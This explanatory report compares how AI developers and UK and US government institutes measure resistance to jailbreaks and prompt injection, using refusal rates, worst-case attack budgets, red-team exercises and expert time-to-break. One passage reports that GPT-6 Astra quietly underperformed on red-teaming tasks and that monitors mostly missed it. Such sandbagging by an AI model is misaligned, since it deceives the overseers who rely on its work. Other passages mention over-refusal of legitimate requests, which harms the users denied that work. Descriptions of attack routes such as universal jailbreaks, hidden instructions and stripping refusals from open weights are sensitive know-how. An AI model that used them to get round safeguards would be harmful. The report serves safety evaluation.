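Anthropic sets no pass mark for its harmless response or prompt injection rates. Its formal thresholds are in two other documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under applicable laws. Anthropic says the framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Under the framework, Anthropic also brings in outside evaluators, who may test the model with its safety training, without it, or both. Their findings inform the risk judgements and the decision to launch.

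In cybersecurity the framework has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model could run such operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 based on tests with the safeguards off. It judged the model close enough to Tier 2 to justify extra blocking on Fable 5.1, then used adversarial testing to check whether the blocking held. It states its conclusion from that testing qualitatively, without a rate. It has found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most serious class of its severity scale, and it considers the safeguards extremely difficult, "though not impossible", to break.

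A threshold also leaves room for judgement when a test result is hard to interpret. In one test, a version of Anthropic's model without the usual safety training ran two simulated social media campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to inflame political divisions. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people. The normal version refused both tasks, and Anthropic released the model and is working on a better test and stronger safeguards.

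Both reasons are legitimate, but neither makes the model less capable than its score indicates, and a company that accepts them must decide what evidence would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz raises this problem with the biology thresholds in the November card. He agrees with Anthropic that the new model stays below the higher threshold, and he thinks such decisions are usually good. But he says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and he asks it to specify what higher number would have crossed that threshold.

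## OpenAI's system cards: hard cases from real use and worst-case attack budgets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company has rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this policy to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

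Most of the compliance rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure the model without its surrounding classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI and outside testers also attacked the model and its safeguards together. Those tests are closer to what a real attacker would face, but OpenAI reports most of their results in words.

### Conversations that earlier models handled badly

OpenAI's main test of everyday safety is its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models were scoring close to the maximum on older tests. It built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and it scores each model by the share of responses that follow its policies. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

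The reference population is therefore something like "conversations that were hard for earlier OpenAI models". Converting the score into a rate for ordinary users requires knowing how common such conversations are, and OpenAI's card doesn't include that figure. Suppose a model scores 90% on the benchmark because it responds safely to 90% of the hard cases, and it responds safely to everything else. It would respond unsafely in one conversation in a thousand if one in a hundred were hard, but in only one in 100,000 if one in 10,000 were hard.

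This makes the benchmark useful to engineers looking for the remaining failures, but a customer can learn very little from it about how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for general readers, is even less clear about which requests were tested. It says Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from both real use and adversarial red-teaming. It doesn't give the proportions, so readers can't tell how much the red-teaming requests count.

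OpenAI also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an adversarial user responds to the model's messages. It reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic grades whole conversations as pass or fail, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared, even on the same subject.

### Attacks written for older models

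OpenAI starts its jailbreak testing with a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of these attackers is GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks. Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training.

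The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
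| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 10.3% score in the table comes from prompts that OpenAI's attackers wrote specifically to beat older models, and OpenAI says it expected the low scores. On another set of severe biology prompts, which OpenAI took from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, the same model scored 94.3% for safety.

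The choice of prompts can make equally robust models score very differently. If two models each fail on 10% of jailbreaks, though not the same ones, and testers keep only the jailbreaks that worked against the older model, it will score about 0% and the newer one about 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts in the real set, so OpenAI evidently did not keep only the ones that worked against it. The Production Benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias, because OpenAI built them around its older models' weaknesses.

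It is fairer to compare the three GPT-6 models with each other, since the attackers wrote their prompts for earlier models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and Luna 73.8%, a gap that the selection of prompts can't easily explain. Luna scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

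The held-out attacker tests whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or just the ones it had trained on. OpenAI doesn't report results for the two halves separately, but even if all of Astra's failures had come from the held-out attacker, Astra would still have refused about 96% of that attacker's severe biology prompts and 83% of its cybersecurity prompts. The training therefore carries over to at least one unfamiliar attacker. The prompts in both halves are fixed, though, so the test doesn't show how well Astra resists someone who can try out prompts on it.

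### Surviving every attempt

OpenAI's other jailbreak test uses adaptive attackers that probe the model over several turns. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises. It held them out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

The scoring is unusually strict because the model passes at an attack budget of *n* only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. OpenAI calls the pass rate the worst-case defender success rate and plots it against *n*. At *n* = 1, the rate is the ordinary average over single attempts, and it can only stay level or fall as *n* increases.

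The curve therefore shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker, which a rate for one attempt does not. A steep fall means that retrying makes success much more likely, while a flat curve means that an attacker who fails once will probably keep failing.

OpenAI publishes the curve without stating its values in the text, and reports that Astra improves on earlier models. OpenAI has since updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on that update, that both beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. That is a better result than a lead at one budget, because a model that leads on the first attempt can fall behind by the hundredth.

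The worst-case test is in one respect stricter than OpenAI's threat model for biology. A model fails the test at its first unsafe answer, but OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If a project needed 20 useful answers and each attempt had a 2% chance of producing one, the attacker would need about a thousand attempts on average.

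This reassurance doesn't hold if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which would probably produce the other 19 answers too. The curve doesn't distinguish the two cases, so OpenAI had to look for universal jailbreaks separately.

### Averages for prompt injection

For prompt injection, GPT-Red hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI again reports a plain average, the agent's success rate per query. With Astra, that rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

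An average success rate is informative about an attacker who sends one trap to many people. Of a thousand agents that each read one of these attacks, about 38 would have obeyed at the old rate and two at the new one. The average is less informative about an attacker who repeatedly targets one person. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, this attacker would need 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. The number could be far smaller in a scenario where attacks succeed more easily.

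The GPT-Red result also calls for caution because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's approach and mentions no held-out attacker for this test. Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks, which Anthropic also uses, provides an outside check. An attacker with fifteen attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, fifteen attempts would give about 3%. The attacks and tasks are different, so the gap doesn't prove anything by itself, but its direction is what one would expect if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red better than other attackers.

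OpenAI also tests what it calls direct prompt injection, in which users try to override the developer's instructions. These attacks are closer to jailbreaks as defined here, because the user is the attacker. Astra resisted 99.99% of them.

Astra's figures don't cover most of ChatGPT's plans. According to 鲍, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol to paying users and GPT-6 Luna to free users in October, and the models scored 97.13% and 95.80% respectively on hidden instructions. If the October test was the same as September's, Luna fails about twenty times as often as Astra.

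On 29 September OpenAI added results for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle email and other recurring work for their users. GPT-Red, which had the rules for when a dot must ask for confirmation, wrote attack emails with realistic senders. OpenAI delivered 500 emails in each of 100 runs. Of these 50,000 emails, 16,600 were attacks, and OpenAI recorded no successful attacks. In another test GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote one email in response to the dot's behaviour, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

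Human testers' attacks through attachments and hidden instructions generally failed, but the testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. The automated results alone gave OpenAI no reason to change the confirmation rules, but it changed them after the human testing and repeated some of the scenarios. It acknowledges that vulnerabilities remain, but judged release appropriate because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

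### Retired tests

A test can no longer distinguish between models when nearly all of them pass it. OpenAI calls such tests saturated and regularly drops them. For Astra, it retired two prompt injection tests, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling. In 2025, its cards for the first GPT-5 models still measured jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, an academic test that combined harmful requests with known jailbreaks. The prompts in the Astra card come instead from OpenAI's own attacker models.

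Replacing easy tests is sensible, but each replacement shifts the test set towards harder prompts, so scores can fall from one card to the next while the models improve. Someone who compared a near-perfect result from an old card with GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% on high-risk biology would think that OpenAI's safeguards had collapsed.

OpenAI warns against such comparisons and runs older models on the new tests instead. This tests all the models on the same prompts, but it exaggerates progress when the prompts were written to make the older models fail. OpenAI could correct for this by choosing some prompts without regard to which models fail on them and reusing those prompts in each card. They would show a trend until they eventually saturated.

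The figures can shift within weeks. In the September card, GPT-6 Sol gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe biology prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.7%. According to 鲍, the October results work out to 2.0% and 4.6%. The older model's failure rate was therefore about 28 times the newer model's in September, but only a little over twice as high in October. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol between the two tests, which may explain its higher rate, but the older model's rate also changed, so the test or the version of that model probably changed too.

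The selection of tests also changed. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but none on the static set from September.

### Attacking the whole system

Someone who attacks Astra through an ordinary account has to get past other safeguards as well as the model's refusals. One set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check runs for harmful content. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology and cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model that can block the response. OpenAI can ban accounts that keep trying, or switch them to a version of Astra that refuses more.

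OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model covers whole campaigns rather than single answers. An attacker may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, reuse a jailbreak, or take over a trusted user's account. The worst outcomes OpenAI considers include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

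OpenAI first attacked this system itself. It replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, counting only the computing used by the model under attack.

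The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but the automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them. The 200,000 hours of searching show a serious effort, but OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreaks it found or how much searching each one took, so readers can't tell how much effort an attacker would need.

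Automated red-teaming also depends on the attacking model performing at its full ability. Kovacs (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on such work and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it (*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

Four private red-teaming firms then tried to jailbreak the system. They used a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more efficiently than an ordinary customer. OpenAI rates a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks and then by how much of the model's ability survives, because a jailbreak can confuse a model so badly that its answers are useless. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measures the surviving ability by running the jailbroken model on ExploitBench.

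None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria, which is encouraging, especially given their access. They may still have gotten harmful answers, since lesser failures don't count. OpenAI doesn't state how many hours the firms worked. Its own searches found jailbreaks that helped with exploit development, so the firms may have had too little time or started after OpenAI had fixed the worst problems.

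SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the safeguarded system with requests it had sorted into ones to refuse and ones to allow. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

The full system answered 17% of SecureBio's forbidden requests, although Astra alone complied with only 2–3% of the biology jailbreaks. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio's standard for what is forbidden differs from that of OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, judges responses against its own policy.

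### How OpenAI decided the safeguards were enough

OpenAI collected the evidence in an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary in the card. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and the company's leaders then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. OpenAI keeps some details private because they could help attackers.

Adversarial testing clearly counted in this decision, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much. It does publish thresholds for many of its tests of dangerous ability. On a set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.78%, above the threshold of 31%, which is about what a strong expert scores. OpenAI also adjusts these tests for refusals. Astra scored 63.33% on hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but 90% once OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The card has no comparable threshold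 for jailbreaks, such as a minimum refusal rate or an attack budget that the safeguards must withstand.

A fixed number would have drawbacks. OpenAI could choose its test prompts to meet it, and a good score on one layer might hide a weakness in another. OpenAI also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them hard to find. But that standard still needs a specified level of difficulty. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards passed comfortably or barely, or what result would have delayed the launch.

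A model's refusal rate alone may show little about whether its safeguards as a whole are sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in biology and cybersecurity and described its safeguards as enough "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Two months later, the model refused about one in ten of the severe biology jailbreaks. Both findings can be right if the classifiers and account bans would have stopped most of the others. Testing those jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards active would settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

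OpenAI also lets approved security workers bypass most of the cyber safeguards through a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involve writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need this ability, but a stolen account might be cheaper for a criminal than a jailbreak, and the jailbreak rates don't cover this route. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, and it still blocks the most dangerous work.

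### GPT-6.2 and a late repair

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity, and Astra became its first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. But resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI disclosed this and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He welcomes the plain disclosure and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

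The new card also places jailbreak robustness in the Preparedness assessment, among the safeguards. In September, the static and multi-turn results were in a separate chapter, well away from the finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one failure in more detail. On 26 October, SecureBio received access to the model, including a variant with the system-level biology classifiers off. SecureBio asked this variant for help with evading biosecurity screening, which earlier OpenAI models had refused to give in the same set-up. The new variant rarely refused. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every such request.

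The versions with full production safeguards refused every time. If SecureBio had tested only those versions, it would have recorded a perfect score and missed that one layer had almost stopped working. The model itself would then have refused little of what an attacker asked for after getting around the classifiers.

In this episode, an outside test clearly led OpenAI to change a model before release. But OpenAI had a week to fix the model, and SecureBio had another week before its final report on 13 November. A perfect score on the task that exposed the problem is also weaker evidence than one on a new task, because OpenAI knew what it had to fix.

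## Google, xAI, Meta and developers of open-weight models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a numerical threshold for jailbreak resistance that a model must meet before release. xAI, which develops the Grok models, came closer in the December 2025 version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which required a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version no longer contains that limit.

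### A limit of one in twenty

xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested OpenAI's models. The set mixed harmless questions with restricted ones, and the limit applied only to the restricted ones. They covered steps at which xAI thought it could hold up a weapons project, such as acquiring dangerous materials or getting around supply controls. xAI reserved the right to answer such questions for vetted users, or for anyone if the information was easy to find online.

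This is a condition for release, like the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' imaginary example, rather than a score for readers to interpret. A model that answers 6% of the restricted questions should not be released, but 4.9% is as acceptable as 0.1%. If a new model answered 4.9% when its predecessor had answered 0.1%, readers would know only if the developer published the score.

How strict the limit is depends on the prompts, but the sentence that sets it doesn't mention jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the August 2025 version, which xAI (2025) called its *Risk Management Framework*, for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. It argues that the limit would be inadequate even if it applied with jailbreaks.

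Suppose a model answers 1% of restricted questions when they are asked plainly and 30% when they include a jailbreak. Its overall answer rate stays below the 5% limit until jailbroken prompts make up about 14% of the test set. A developer could therefore include some jailbreaks and still pass a model that answers 30% of them.

Including jailbreaks doesn't always make a test harder, either. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for a general set of harmful requests, separate from the biology and chemistry questions. The reasoning version of the model answered 7% of the plain requests but only 2% with a jailbreak added, probably because it recognised the jailbreaks as attacks. Counting the jailbroken prompts on a set like that would have made a 5% limit easier to meet.

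A low average can also hide a serious gap. If the set had 400 restricted questions, a model could answer 19 and still pass. Those answers might be scattered fragments or everything an attacker needs for one difficult step.

A limit constrains a release only if the developer acts on it. The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. When xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the MASK limit had no exception for coding models. It adds that xAI didn't say whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit.

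### From a number to a judgement

Under the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) still requires evaluations before public release. It weighs the probability and scale of harm against the safeguards, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Red-teaming by human experts helps confirm whether a model has reached a risk threshold, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

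Unlike the old rule, an overall judgement lets xAI take account of a severe jailbreak that barely changes an average, or discount a bad score from a faulty test. It also makes the decision much harder to check. Anyone with the test results could have seen whether a model broke the 1-in-20 limit, but an overall judgement can be consistent with almost any result.

xAI's view of hacking changed over the same six months. In December it relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June it was describing frontier models as already able to give attackers meaningful uplift, and it listed tests against both public and non-public jailbreak methods among its defences. Adversarial testing thus became more important to xAI's cybersecurity case just as the framework lost its one numerical limit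 on answering restricted requests.

The card for Grok 4.6, released in August, states that the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dual-use biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework doesn't give those thresholds as numbers, so readers can't tell how far below them the model is. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, while OpenAI's threshold on its own virology questions is 31%. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the contrast shows why readers would want xAI's thresholds as numbers.

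### Grok's separate rates

xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI, having become part of SpaceX. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives absolute rates and keeps the different kinds of attack apart. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. SpaceXAI calls this share "compliance", so lower is better.

| Requests | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with intent from open to well hidden | 1.10% | 0.93% |
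| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Not given | 1.0% |

SpaceXAI ran the jailbreak tests with its production safeguards on. The standard set contains published techniques and others that the company found itself, and the long-horizon set contains attacks that develop over many turns. StrongREJECT is the academic test that OpenAI used in 2025 and has since replaced.

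Resistance to the standard jailbreaks improved about eighteenfold, while the answer rate on StrongREJECT more than doubled. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,700 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against Grok 4.6 at the standard jailbreak rate, and 18 at the StrongREJECT rate. A single pooled rate would not have shown this difference, and neither would a 5% limit, since the model passes on every row.

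SpaceXAI doesn't explain the StrongREJECT result. Perhaps it patches its safeguards against the attacks in its own continuously updated collection, and the protection carries over poorly to other attacks. Even the better figures are weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July the testing group FAR.AI broke the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

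An earlier card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), measured the effect of a jailbreak more precisely by testing whether it made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. This excludes answers the model would have given anyway. However, xAI used single-message templates, so the attacker couldn't adapt. Outside evaluators also red-teamed the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers, but they tested an early version, whose behaviour may have changed before release.

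SpaceXAI uses its own test, HackerBench, for hacking requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused none of the harmless ones. But SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI permit some security work that could also help an attacker, so part of the gap may reflect different rules rather than weaker safeguards.

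SpaceXAI adds filters for biological weapons, self-harm and other severe harms to Grok only on "some deployment surfaces", so customers elsewhere may get a less protected model. Grok 4.6's rates are easier to interpret than Fable 5.1's because Grok 4.6 never passes requests to a different model. The Grok 4.6 card has no section on prompt injection. Earlier Grok cards reported results from AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection test, and SpaceXAI may have continued such tests without publishing the results.

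The August rates may not hold for Grok 4.7, which SpaceX released on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed record scores on HackerBench and on a biosecurity benchmark from LatchBio, an outside firm.

In a September post about LatchBio's test of Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI was unusually explicit about how it weighs over-refusal. It considers the risk from refusing routine biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because such refusals can hinder outbreak detection and other research. That position is defensible, but a developer still has to decide how many wrongly refused biologists to accept for each attacker blocked. Biologists presumably ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones, and the worst harmful answer could do far more damage than any single refusal.

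### Google's changes against an earlier model

Google reports its safety results in a form that is harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives scores from internal safety tests as increases or decreases relative to an earlier model. The tests were automated, and Google notes that the results are "not human evaluation or red teaming", so the scores don't include its red teams' findings.

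If Google runs both models on the same prompts, a difference between their results can't come from a harder test, as it can when readers compare OpenAI's cards from different years. But readers can't tell from the change alone how often either model fails. A fall of two percentage points could be from 3% to 1% or from 42% to 40%.

To find the absolute rate, readers would need a starting figure and an unbroken series of changes on the same test. Google's cards also depend heavily on one another. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its safety policies and its approach to evaluation. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card listed jailbreaks under known limitations and stated that the company was "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and had strengthened its mitigations. This admission is candid but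 gives customers no result to compare with another model's.

Google may have changed its approach with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest main model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of the Argon card to 13 October.

Google covers severe risks in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Google tests whether a model has reached one of these levels and prepares mitigations for when it does. A model that reaches a level needs good enough safeguards, but the level measures only what the model can do. Jailbreak tests would have to provide much of the evidence on whether the safeguards are good enough.

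Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. In July 2026 it was still the only model report on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, although Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. On that page, Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate" but doesn't name any.

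### When the attacker has the weights

All these rates apply only to attackers who send prompts to a model on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately without any classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see their requests, ban them or fix their copy.

An attacker who has a model's weights needs fewer attempts. Suppose an attacker wants 200 useful answers. If each attempt on a hosted model has a 1% chance of success, that takes 20,000 attempts on average, and a developer who monitors its traffic has many chances to notice. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals once and then needs only about 200 requests, whatever the original refusal rate was. If they share the altered model, others don't have to remove the refusals themselves.

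A universal jailbreak against a hosted model has a similar effect, but the developer can block it once it's discovered, while published weights stay available. Closed developers face the same danger if someone steals their weights, so the usefulness of their jailbreak rates depends on their security. In December 2025 xAI described its security as sufficient against a motivated thief without state backing, which leaves open whether a government could steal the weights.

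Testing an open-weight model's abilities with the safeguards removed is therefore the most informative way to assess what a determined attacker could do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI run such tests too. The results show which abilities a closed model's safeguards have to block, whereas an attacker with an open-weight model gets those abilities directly.

Refusal rates still matter for everyone who uses an open-weight model without modifying it. A teenager in distress who talks to an app built on one, for example, probably hasn't retrained it. Prompt injection tests also remain relevant, because the attacker is a third party who can't alter the victim's copy. But that attacker can practise on an identical copy indefinitely without being noticed. A low success rate for recorded attacks is therefore even less reassuring than it is for a closed model, and it is realistic to assume a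 strong adaptive attacker with a large budget.

Some companies face both attackers who can only query a model and attackers who have its weights. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private but publishes those of its smaller Gemma models, including Gemma 4 in April 2026. The same refusal rate would be much weaker evidence of protection for Gemma than for Gemini.

### Removing the knowledge from training

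Developers of open-weight models can also remove dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data. This safeguard is harder to strip out than refusals.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where an attacker who holds the weights can reach it by removing the refusals. Keeping the material out of the training data guards against that attacker, because the model never learns it. A test of hacking ability measures this safeguard better than a refusal rate would.

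The effect may be limited, though, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about how software works, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the product.

An attacker could also put some of the missing material back by training the model on it. A developer could measure that risk by giving a red team the weights, a collection of hacking material and a fixed computing budget, then seeing how much of the lost ability the team restores. If the team restored most of it in an afternoon, the safeguard would mainly stop people who don't know how to train a model.

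The approach also limits defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI can give approved security workers a less restricted version of a model and keep the public on a safer one. A developer can't separate the two groups once it has published the weights, so anything it removes is unavailable to both.

### Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba

The available comparisons of these three developers are old and cover a different kind of test. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed "None" for DeepSeek's R1 under biological and chemical risks. The indicator covers published tests of dangerous abilities, so the entry doesn't show how R1 responds to jailbreaks, and DeepSeek may have run tests it didn't publish.

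A November edition, also titled Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covered Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that Meta has since released a newer model. Neither edition covers Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. These comparisons can't establish what Meta's current framework requires, or whether Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish jailbreak rates for their latest models. This missing information is not evidence that the companies skipped the tests.

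## The UK and US government institutes: how long an expert needs to break the safeguards

Developers choose the attackers in most of the tests they report in their system cards. Two government bodies also attack frontier models, and they have published different measures. UK AISI times how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. CAISI, its American counterpart, has counted how often models answer harmful requests when the attacker uses a widely known jailbreak.

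### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI measures how long its experts, posing as attackers, take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers broke the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, which got answers to 98% of their requests about biological misuse. They needed over seven hours and a new, complex attack to break the later model's safeguards, and that attack got answers to 89%. The time required rose about 40-fold while the success rate fell by only nine percentage points, so the success rates alone don't show most of the improvement.

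By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It attributes the longer times to extra layers of protection, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff. It warns that the percentages may be a poor guide to risk, because they don't measure whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

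Two newer results concern hacking. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long agent tasks. In July, OpenAI reported that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some of them let an agent work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to perform just as well on public hacking benchmarks.

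The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because the figures cover different domains and different attackers, who have had more practice. Davies, whose team does this work, says that whenever defenders have made progress, his side has found more sophisticated attacks, and he expects that to continue. The time to break a safeguard depends on the skill of the attackers at the time as well as the strength of the defence, so it stays flat if both improve at the same pace.

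### Ten minutes or five hours for the same model

Davies calls the time needed to break a model's safeguards a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The comparisons in his talk and in the Trends Report show why a single figure for a model can be misleading.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
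| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |

The third row is the hardest to summarize in a single number. A developer could truthfully cite five hours and a critic ten minutes for the same model. That 30-fold gap is close to the 40-fold gap between the two generations.

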